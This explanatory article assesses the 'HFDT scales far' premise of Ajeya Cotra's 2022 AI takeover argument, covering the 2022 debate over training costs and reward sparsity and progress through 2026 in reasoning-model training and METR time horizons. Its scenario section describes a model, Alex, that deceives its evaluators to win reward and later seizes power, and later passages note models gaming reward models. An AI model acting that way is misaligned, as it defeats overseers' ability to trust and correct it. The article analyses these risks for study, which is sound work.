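# The "HFDT scales far" assumption in Ajeya Cotra's AI takeover scenario

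## What Cotra assumed in 2022 and the training recipe behind it

Human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, is a way of training AI. A company trains one large neural network on many kinds of difficult tasks, reinforcing whatever behavior scored well with human judges and on other measures of performance. Ajeya Cotra named the method in a July 2022 essay, which argues that companies that race ahead with it will probably lose control of the world to their own AI systems. One of her argument's three premises, the "HFDT scales far" assumption, is that the method works well enough to produce AI that does frontier research by itself.

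Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. She had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, appeared on Cold Takes, the blog of her manager, Holden Karnofsky. She now assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, according to its staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*.

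"Transformative AI" was an established term at Open Philanthropy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra described it as software with as much impact as the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. She measured this as a tenfold rise in economic growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The 2022 essay defines it more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in science and technology. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* had already described one kind of AI that would do this, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA can be one system or a collection of systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science, and in Cotra's story it is a single model.

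In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on its own servers, rewarding it for performing well on a wide range of tasks and for behaving in ways that human evaluators judge safe. Alex becomes a capable, creative planner that understands how its training works and what its evaluators look for. It gets the most reward by appearing safe while misleading people when that helps, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Magma then releases copies of Alex to do research; Cotra suggests hundreds of thousands or millions. Technology advances so fast that Magma's staff can no longer follow what the copies are doing, and eventually the copies do better by seizing power than by continuing to please humans.

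### The three premises

Cotra thinks a takeover more likely than not if all three of the following hold:

- Racing forward: AI companies try aggressively to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity.
- HFDT scales far: applying HFDT to larger models and to more and harder tasks eventually yields models that advance frontier science and technology autonomously, and that go on getting more powerful after that, with no change to the high-level training strategy.
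- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

"More likely than not" is therefore a conditional estimate. In the LessWrong comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%.

Cotra explicitly adopts the racing forward and naive safety effort premises as a starting point, not because she believes them. In her experience, conversations about takeover tend to turn to how people would react to warning signs, or whether they would build such dangerous systems at all, and she wanted to set that aside and see what happens if nobody does anything special. She did expect, though, that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build it first, and that everyone else will feel pressure to keep up.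 By contrast, she finds the HFDT premise itself "plausible enough that it's worth zooming in on", but says she will not defend it in the essay.

So Cotra offers no support for the argument's one premise about what the technology can do. A footnote lists a few ways it might fail, such as models too large to afford or too few sufficiently hard tasks. That is a reasonable way to write a conditional argument, but a reader who doubts the premise will find little in the essay to change their mind.

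"HFDT scales far" is also really three claims, and someone could accept one without the others.

The most prominent assumption is that the recipe can train Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, to do frontier research autonomously. Cotra has in mind research in chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and machine learning itself. Alex should be able to do everything a human scientist can do while sitting at a computer, from answering email to running engineering software to training other models. An excellent assistant that still needed a human scientist to choose the problems and judge the results would not meet this standard.

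Cotra also assumes that progress continues beyond the level of a good human scientist, so a recipe that stalled there would satisfy only part of her premise. In the story, Magma keeps training Alex after release, using signals such as the efficiency of its chip designs, whether experiments support its hypotheses, and how much money it earns per day. Research by copies of Alex then pays for more copies, makes each one cheaper to run, and improves the model itself.

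The remaining claim is that none of this requires a new training strategy, only bigger models and different tasks. This is looser than it sounds, because it only rules out a new "high-level" strategy. When Cotra compares Alex with the models of 2022, she lists differences in the scale and quality of the data and in the model's architecture, as well as in size and tasks. In the essay's *Appendices*, also on Cold Takes, she sketches one possible design, a network that reads the screen, keeps a running internal state, and stores and retrieves "memories" from a database that Magma wipes at the start of each attempt. She included the database because the networks she was describing had trouble remembering things over very long tasks. Magma may therefore need some real engineering inventions, which the premise allows as long as the training method stays the same.

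Cotra states the premise more strongly later in the essay, where she writes that by the end of training, many copies of Alex could radically accelerate research and could also defeat all of humanity combined. The opening statement of the premise does not mention defeating anyone. The takeover argument needs the stronger version, but a person might well believe that HFDT will automate research and still doubt that a population of automated researchers could overpower every government on Earth.

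### How Magma trains Alex

All of Alex's training uses gradient descent, the standard procedure for neural networks. Researchers give the model an example, it produces an output, and the procedure nudges the model's internal numbers so that it would do slightly better on that example. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. To keep things concrete, Cotra pretends that Alex uses a computer just as a person does: it takes in an image of the screen and puts out a keystroke or a mouse movement. (She expects a real system to use formats better suited to machines.)

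Training has three stages.

1. Prediction. Alex learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. This gives it broad knowledge that makes the later stages easier.
2. Imitation. Alex learns to do what a human would do after seeing the same sequence of screens. The data might be screen recordings and keystroke logs from the laptops of Magma's employees. By now Alex behaves roughly like a person at a computer instead of pressing random keys.
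3. Reinforcement learning. Alex acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradient descent makes the highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

The reinforcement learning is "episodic", which means that Magma divides it into separate attempts. One attempt is an episode, and an episode is a string of timesteps. In each timestep Alex gets an observation, takes an action (possibly doing nothing), gets a new observation, and sometimes gets a reward, which is just a number. Episodes can differ in length, as games of chess do. Alex's training pushes it to maximise the discounted sum of rewards from the present moment to the end of the episode. In the usual notation, if n timesteps remain and the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, that sum is

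r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the less a distant reward counts. With γ close to 1, it can be worth giving up reward now for the sake of a result much later in the episode. This matters because the episodes Cotra has in mind can be very long. In the appendices, a single one might run to millions of timesteps and take in a whole research project, from noticing an odd phenomenon through hypotheses and experiments to writing the paper.

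In Cotra's examples, Alex's rewards come from a mix of human judgment and automatic measurement that varies by task. On hard mathematics puzzles, Alex gets a higher reward the faster it answers and the closer to correct humans judge the answer to be. When it writes software, the reward depends partly on how efficiently the code runs and whether a compiler finds bugs, and partly on what human reviewers think of the style. For business advice, evaluators consider how promising an idea sounds and how well it works when people try it, and they give a negative reward for illegal plans. Rewards for games can be almost fully automatic, based on the score, but Magma might add an opportunity to cheat unnoticed and reward an honest loss far more than a win by cheating.

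The tasks are varied so that the model learns general skills. Cotra starts from language models, which in 2022 could already respond fairly sensibly to requests they had never seen. A model can predict many kinds of text somewhat well using crude statistics, and it can predict one narrow kind (her example is wedding announcements in the *New York Times*) by memorising. Neither method is enough to predict many kinds of text with high accuracy, so training pushes the model towards more general principles, such as how causes lead to effects or how people tend to behave, which carry over to new situations. Cotra expects hard and varied reinforcement learning to extend this effect. This is the closest she comes to saying why HFDT might scale far, though she offers it as a reason to expect that Alex, already assumed to be powerful, would have general skills.

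### What counts as baseline HFDT

Despite its name, HFDT does not require humans to give all the rewards. Cotra expects developers to mix human judgments with automated signals, and she allows evaluators to defer entirely to an automated score on some tasks. She compares this to an employee whose standing depends on the opinion of a boss who looks mostly at sales figures. HFDT excludes training in which every reward is automated, large collections of small specialised models that people chain together by hand, and programming an AI directly.

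Cotra put human feedback in the name to stress how much the training depends on human judgment, and she concentrates on the dangers of that part because researchers disagreed about it. She writes that many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards carry a high risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its makers intended, but most of them were optimistic about human feedback. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, she says that safety-minded researchers had taken up human feedback in part to move companies away from the worse plan of training on automatic goals, like winning games and proving theorems, and hoping that a helpful system came out. She does not say how much human judgment a recipe needs. If automatic checks supply most of the reward and people only a little, the recipe is still a mixture, but it is harder to call human judgment "central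 to training", as she does.

"Baseline" HFDT is narrower still. It rewards actions and outcomes that look good to humans, and it uses only methods that developers had already applied successfully to leading models, such as the next-word prediction that produced GPT-3, the imitation that gave the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar its start, and the human feedback that taught models to follow instructions. Cotra excludes two families of methods. The first is feedback on a model's internal computation, such as penalising signs that the model is working out a lie, because baseline HFDT judges only what the model finally does. The second is advanced forms of debate or amplification, in which AI systems argue against each other or break a hard question into easier ones so that humans can check work they could not judge alone. Simple forms are compatible with the baseline. Cotra counts a form as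 advanced if it would keep supervision strong enough that models in training reliably fail to deceive their supervisors, and she saw no strong evidence that anyone could build one.

These exclusions are about safety more than capability. Cotra left out methods that might make Alex safer because she wanted to show what happens without them. In the LessWrong comments, she says she chose "pretty naive strategies" on purpose and would cover more promising ones in later posts.

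### Why start here

Cotra chose this premise mainly because she thought it would not require learning to do anything fundamentally new. In her view, a team could start training something like Alex right away if it had an untrained network of the right size and design, enough computing power, and the money to hire a huge number of people to write and grade tasks. The project would still be enormous. She also reports that a growing number of executives and researchers at AI companies believed something like this could work soon, and that several major companies were trying to scale it up.

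Karnofsky makes the more general case in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a companion piece on Cold Takes. He calls his approach nearcasting, which means asking how transformative AI would go if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, built with today's methods. He suggests asking "what destination it's pointed at right now" before asking where a ship will end up. The near case is the easiest to picture, and people can adjust the picture afterwards. It is also the most urgent case if transformative AI comes within ten years, which he did not rule out. His later *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* keeps Magma and HFDT but drops the assumptions of racing and naivety, giving the company between six months and two years to prepare special safety measures.

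Cotra says the scenario is "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI will arrive. She thought transformative AI plausible within 15 to 30 years, but expected slower progress and more division of labour between different models. She also expected models to be trained continuously over many years, with each product gradually developing into the next and no single point at which a finished Alex leaves the laboratory. Karnofsky likewise expected many kinds of AI to grow into PASTA together, with some managing or judging the work of others. But Cotra also put more than 5% on transformative AI by 2032, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to be developed in roughly the way Magma does it. Her expectations have since moved closer to that date. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that AI better than the best human experts at any remote computer work would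 probably appear in the early 2030s.

Cotra believed her arguments would mostly apply to the slower scenario. The most important exception she saw was a world that already contains many models nearly as intelligent as Alex, since those models might supervise Alex better than humans could. She thought turning that into a working plan would be far from straightforward.

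## The 2022 dispute over whether the recipe could work

Cotra's footnote gives three ways HFDT might fail. The model it requires might be far too large for anyone to afford soon. Developers might be unable to make tasks that are hard and varied enough. Or they might run into "optimization difficulties", meaning that a network able to do research could exist but gradient descent would not find it.

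Cost is the weakest of these objections to the premise, which is only that HFDT gets there "eventually". If nobody could afford such a model in 2022, Alex would come later, but the recipe could still work. Another of Cotra's footnotes, on how fast Alex might think, gives a sense of the scale. If each synapse in a human brain stores about one byte, the brain holds around 10¹⁴ bytes. The A100, a leading AI chip of the time, held about 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes. Storing a network with as much information as a brain would therefore take roughly 1,000 of these chips, and large AI companies already had thousands. Training the network would cost far more than storing it, because it would have to run through a huge number of years of experience.

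The other two problems are harder to wait out, and critics of the premise concentrated on them.

### An objection from the research loop

The most direct challenge came in the comments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where Cotra also posted her essay. A machine-learning PhD student at Cambridge put the chance that baseline HFDT would lead to PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate research, at "approximately 0". The student did not dispute the rest of the essay's reasoning, but did not see what to take from the essay if its starting assumption was false.

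To show how much PASTA demands, the student drew on Karnofsky's description and listed ten steps in the research loop:

1. Read research papers.
2. Identify gaps and open problems.
3. Choose a problem.
4. Generate hypotheses that might solve it.
5. Generate ideas for experiments to test them.
6. Judge those ideas and select the experiments to run.
7. Carry out the experiments.
8. Select a hypothesis in light of the results.
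9. Write a paper.
10. Judge how good the paper is.

The student thought that generating hypotheses, generating experiments, judging experiments, selecting a hypothesis and judging the paper would each need significant breakthroughs. Any system that could do them might need roughly human-level general intelligence. (It is a little odd that choosing a problem is not on this list, since it can take years to find out that a problem was a bad choice.)

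The student granted that HFDT could automate parts of the loop, such as drafting papers or controlling a robot in a constrained laboratory. But the student argued that such a system would only be a research assistant, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and that the speed of research would still be limited by how fast people could pick the good ideas.

The student gave three reasons why these steps would be hard to train. First, good feedback is hard for humans to give, because an expert can read a proposed experiment and still not know whether it is worth running. Second, rewards are sparse, so the model acts many times for each reward it receives. Third, episodes can be extremely long, so a reward may arrive months after the decision that earned it. In the student's reading of the research, reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked well only in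 highly constrained settings, with short episodes and frequent, accurate feedback. The student cited experiments with ReQueST, a method that learns what to reward from human feedback, in which performance fell significantly as soon as feedback became sparse.

This is a gap in Cotra's account, though she had noticed part of it. In her sketch of Alex's design, the network predicts the episode's final reward at every timestep, to help it connect each decision with its eventual effect. She also suggests that Magma might break long episodes into shorter chunks. She offers both as possibilities, without evidence that they would work over a whole research project.

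### The replies

Three people answered the student. The first, who worked at OpenAI, mainly asked for the reasons behind the claim. Xander123, who posted on the forum about AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, objected to the number, arguing that the student's only evidence was an expectation that tasks which are hard now will stay hard as models grow, and that such predictions are easy to get wrong. Xander123 added that some fields may not have the feedback problem. In mathematics, checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a model can attempt very difficult problems and still receive accurate rewards.

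The point about mathematics weakens the claim that research in general is out of reach, but it doesn't address every part of the loop. Checking a proof can show that a theorem is true but not whether it is important. Training a model on theorems that take months of exploration might not teach it which intermediate results are useful, either. Failed attempts earn no reward, so the model would have to prove some of these theorems before it could learn from them, and it might never do so without already having a sense of which results are useful.

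Fields also differ a great deal in how easily anyone can check a result. Cotra draws this distinction when discussing whether Alex could be required to justify its claims. She thinks this would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive, and badly in policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology. Her concern there is honesty, but the difference also matters for capability, because good research is hard to reward when results are hard to check.

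A third commenter compared the objection with what people might have said about language models. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. A sceptic that year could have listed tasks that language models were bad at and concluded that they would never do them without a breakthrough. By 2022, language models could do many of those tasks.

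The student conceded that prediction is difficult, but replied that this argument proves too much, because if current difficulty never counts as evidence that a breakthrough is needed, nobody could ever have grounds for expecting to need one. The student also saw a difference between the two cases. The paper that introduced the transformer had tested a small version and a large one, and the large one did much better, which gave some sign of where to go next. Early work on human feedback had no comparable result showing how to scale up to sparse rewards and long episodes.

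The third commenter then retreated to the weaker claim that breakthroughs might or might not be needed. They agreed with the rest of the student's reply, including the contrast with the transformer. They also thought that any breakthroughs might not change Cotra's general picture much. A new training method could make "HFDT scales far" false as she wrote it and still produce something very like Alex.

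The comparison with language models is also questionable because a model learning to predict text gets a signal at every word, and the text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to grade anything. A model learning to do research has neither advantage. The success of language models up to 2022 is therefore better evidence about the first stage of Alex's training than about the reinforcement learning the student doubted.

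Even so, "approximately 0" was far too confident. The student had shown that nobody had demonstrated the method on long tasks with sparse rewards, which is a good reason for doubt. But an estimate near zero also requires some reason to think that larger models and better tasks could not make the method work there, and the student had only rules of thumb.

### What researchers believed

The student also said that most machine-learning researchers shared this scepticism. The OpenAI employee was surprised and could not remember ever meeting a researcher who did, but acknowledged that working at OpenAI made meeting one less likely. The student had talked to junior and senior academics and to some people at DeepMind and Google Brain, and said the vast majority thought that combining existing reinforcement learning, language models and human feedback would not get much closer to human-level AI,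 and that many pieces were missing. The student added that OpenAI had bet heavily on one approach and would naturally attract people who believed in it.

Cotra's view that many researchers would bet on something like HFDT also relied on informal conversations. She had met at least a few who thought her scenario was much more likely and much less dangerous than she did. These reports can all be true, since "many" researchers may still be a minority and everyone involved was describing the people they happened to know.

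The student also cited surveys, saying that most researchers did not expect human-level AI within 10 or 20 years. The best-known survey of that year, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, broadly fits this. The research group AI Impacts collected answers from 738 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2059. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, expected faster progress and in 2022 gave a 32% chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years.

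But these forecasts are about timing and don't directly address whether HFDT could work. The student linked the two questions by arguing that if HFDT could produce PASTA at all, it would very likely do so within ten years, so researchers who expected a longer wait must also expect to need something new. Cotra had instead said that *if* transformative AI came soon, it would probably come from something like HFDT. Her claim doesn't imply that HFDT would succeed soon if it could succeed at all. The necessary model might be too expensive for decades, which is the first possibility in her footnote, so a researcher who answered "2059" could still have fully believed that HFDT would work.

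### What long episodes cost

Invented numbers help show how much episode length matters. Suppose Magma trains Alex on 10,000 three-month research projects, and an expert spends four hours grading each one. In a second case, Magma trains Alex on 10,000 one-hour coding tasks, which a computer grades by running tests.

| | Research projects | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one episode | Three months | One hour |
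| Total experience | 2,500 years | About 1.1 years |
| Expert time for grading | 40,000 hours | None |
| Final grades | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Grading 10,000 projects at four hours each would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $4 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. But if training takes a million projects, the bill rises to $400 million and Magma has to find some 2,000 experts for a year. Four hours may also be too little to tell whether three months of research was any good.

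The bigger difference is in how much Alex can learn from each hour of work. Both sets of tasks produce 10,000 final grades, but the research projects require about 2,200 times as much experience to produce them. If Alex acts once a second around the clock, it takes roughly 7.9 million actions in a three-month project and receives a single number at the end from which to learn which of them were good.

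The same problem arises with the discount factor γ, which sets how much a distant reward counts. With γ at 0.9998, a reward one hour away keeps about half its value, and a reward three months away keeps almost none. For the final grade to keep half its value at the start of the project, γ must be about 0.99999991. Magma can set γ that high, but in the simplest forms of reinforcement learning the grade then counts almost equally towards every action in the project, including the mistakes.

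Running copies of Alex in parallel reduces the calendar time needed. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would finish all the projects in three months, and faster copies would finish sooner unless they had to wait for physical experiments. But Magma still has to pay for 2,500 years of computation. It also has to wait for each batch to finish before it can train on the final grades and see whether the updated model does better, so at human speed it gets only about four rounds a year. Running more copies helps explain why a particular project succeeded only by providing more projects to compare.

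Magma could give feedback every week, as a human supervisor would. This would make rewards less sparse, but the grader would have to judge whether a half-finished project is on the right track, which the student thought people could not do reliably.

Alex's earlier training in prediction and imitation may help more, because it could give reinforcement learning some successes to build on. If Alex succeeds at one project in a hundred, 10,000 attempts give about 100 successes to reinforce, but if it succeeds at one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that they give none. Skills from shorter tasks might also carry over to longer ones, as Cotra's argument for varied training suggests. Magma would then need far fewer three-month episodes. Nobody in the 2022 exchange had evidence about how much those skills would carry over.

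Developers could already reduce human grading by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict the graders' judgments. In August 2024, two years after Cotra's essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", because it scores what human raters tend to like rather than whether the answer solves the problem. He added that developers cannot run this training for long before the model learns to game the scores. In his view, nobody had yet convincingly achieved real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. He asked how anyone would give an objective reward even for summarising an article, a much smaller task than a three-month research project.

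## How far the recipe had scaled by December 2026

Karpathy's complaint was soon out of date. A month later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training such models relies much less on human raters than training with human feedback did in 2022.

### From human raters to answer keys

The first popular chat models, such as ChatGPT, learned from human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and their choices were used to train a reward model that scored the chat model's answers.

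OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model trained only to predict text and gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a simple program marked them. Each attempt was then scored against the rest of its group:

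score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

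Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because the model being trained might game it. The version DeepSeek released, R1, also learned from worked examples and had a final round of training that included human preferences. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long.

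Other developers took on that problem. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described in *Kimi K2* (2025) how it turned code changes and bug reports from GitHub into practice tasks. It used each project's tests as the reward and ran more than 10,000 of these software environments at once. For work without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model graded its own attempts against written criteria.

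By the end of 2025, programmers were handing whole projects to agents built on models like Claude Opus 4.5. In the 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says coding agents were AI companies' top priority for training with checkable rewards. He knows of no better explanation for the jump in the agents' abilities than that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again.

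### Is this still HFDT?

| Cotra's definition | Published training recipes since 2025 |
|---|---|
| One large general model | The same |
| Prediction, then imitation, then reinforcement learning | Mostly the same, though DeepSeek also tried skipping imitation |
| Hard and varied tasks | Hard, but weighted towards coding and mathematics |
| Rewards from human judgment and automatic measures | Automatic checks for most reasoning and coding, with human preferences and AI graders for much of the rest |
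| Feedback on what the model does, not on its internal computation | The same |

The high-level strategy has arguably not changed, because Cotra always allowed for automated rewards and the three stages of training are still recognisable.

The case against counting recent progress as HFDT scaling is that Cotra called human judgment central to HFDT, and the biggest recent gains came from a part of training that hardly uses human judgment. Companies never gave up human feedback, but they have moved a good way back towards the automated goals, such as proving theorems, that Cotra considered a worse plan than human feedback in 2022.

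"Yes" is the better reading of her definition, since she set no minimum share for human judgment. But the success of current models mostly shows that reinforcement learning scales when a computer can check the answer. It provides much less evidence about whether human graders could train a model to do good research when no such check exists.

### Does reinforcement learning keep paying off?

One worry is that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or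 hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more.

For example, an untrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the success rate on most problems to 60% but make the model's answers vary so little that it never solves a few of the others. The trained model would be far more useful, but it would solve fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

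That would be a serious limit on HFDT if it held generally, because reinforcement learning could not teach a model to do research that it never managed by luck. But Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 varied problems, much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. So the limit Yue and colleagues found may partly reflect short training on a narrow set of tasks.

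Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how performance grows with computing power in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours of time on AI chips. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing power used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the computing power needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A and 1 for B, the pass rate is 40% at M, 56% at nine times M, and 59.6% at 99 times M. The curve was reliable enough for the researchers to predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from the earlier part of that run.

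A plateau with one model and one set of problems doesn't refute Cotra's premise, which allows for bigger models and harder tasks. Any pass rate on a fixed set of problems has to level off somewhere, and some changes in the study, including a larger model and longer answers, raised the ceiling.

It is also unclear how long the recent pace can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because a company can then no longer scale up reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget. By late November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared.

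### A 27-hour horizon

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely used measure of this progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the task is, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than the person.

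*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

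A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times the current horizon, or about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach it in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the older seven-month doubling time, AI would reach it in the middle of 2030. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a year-long project at 80% reliability is about 31 months away at the 3.6-month rate.

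Errors in the current horizon have little effect on the projected date. METR (2026) estimated in March that its figures could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling and moves the date by under four months. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis he tried.

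A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour. Nobody has tested the relationship between task length and difficulty on year-long projects.

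Cotra has suggested that very long tasks may be easier than the trend implies. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project usually divides into smaller pieces. If AI managers could divide work well enough, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project that well might itself take two months. A mathematician's year of work on a single hard conjecture may not divide at all.

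### Why this does not establish autonomous research

When a model fails a task near its 50% horizon, trying again doesn't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, and only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked. In research there often isn't. If a project had ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody noticed the failures, it would succeed about once in a thousand times.

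The tasks are also unusually self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can check success on most of them. METR compares them to work given to a new hire or a freelancer, who knows much less about the project than the people who normally do it. The tasks leave out much of what the Cambridge student doubted in 2022, such as coming up with hypotheses and judging which experiments are worth running.

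Results on real work are much weaker. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. If their 50% horizon on such work is therefore around three hours, it is a ninth of METR's figure, or about 11 months behind at the current doubling rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) argues that the gap is far larger at 80% reliability and is growing. Naam's comparisons imply an 80% horizon of roughly 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with nearly 27 hours in his extrapolation from METR's results. However, some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, in which case the real-world figures understate what the agents can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six leading models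 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has also tried to test judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful, but the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. So performance is improving on tasks that are hard to check, but from a much lower level.

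AI can greatly speed up research without fully automating it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can do some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

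### Cotra's own forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from just under five hours at the time. She gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the same date, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

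By March, Cotra thought the 24-hour forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her probability of full automation at 10% because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity. METR's November figure was 27 hours, much closer to the original forecast than to the new one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had changed its tasks and Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like the old ones.

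Her January post also included ten forecasts about particular tasks. In five areas she named an easier task that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and a harder one that it probably would not. She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

- Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which met her easier target. The harder one was to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Some people doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough, but she thought her prediction had been "beaten in spirit".
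- Logistics was roughly on track, which meant that little had happened. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Planning a 100-guest wedding, her harder task, was still far out of reach, and she expected poor reliability and judgment to be a serious problem in a project that size.
- Video was also roughly on track, and playing and designing games were a bit ahead.

The mathematics results include solutions to well-known problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This is frontier research, and the "approximately 0" of 2022 looks very bad in comparison. But Erdős had already chosen the problem, and mathematicians could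 agree on whether the answer was right.

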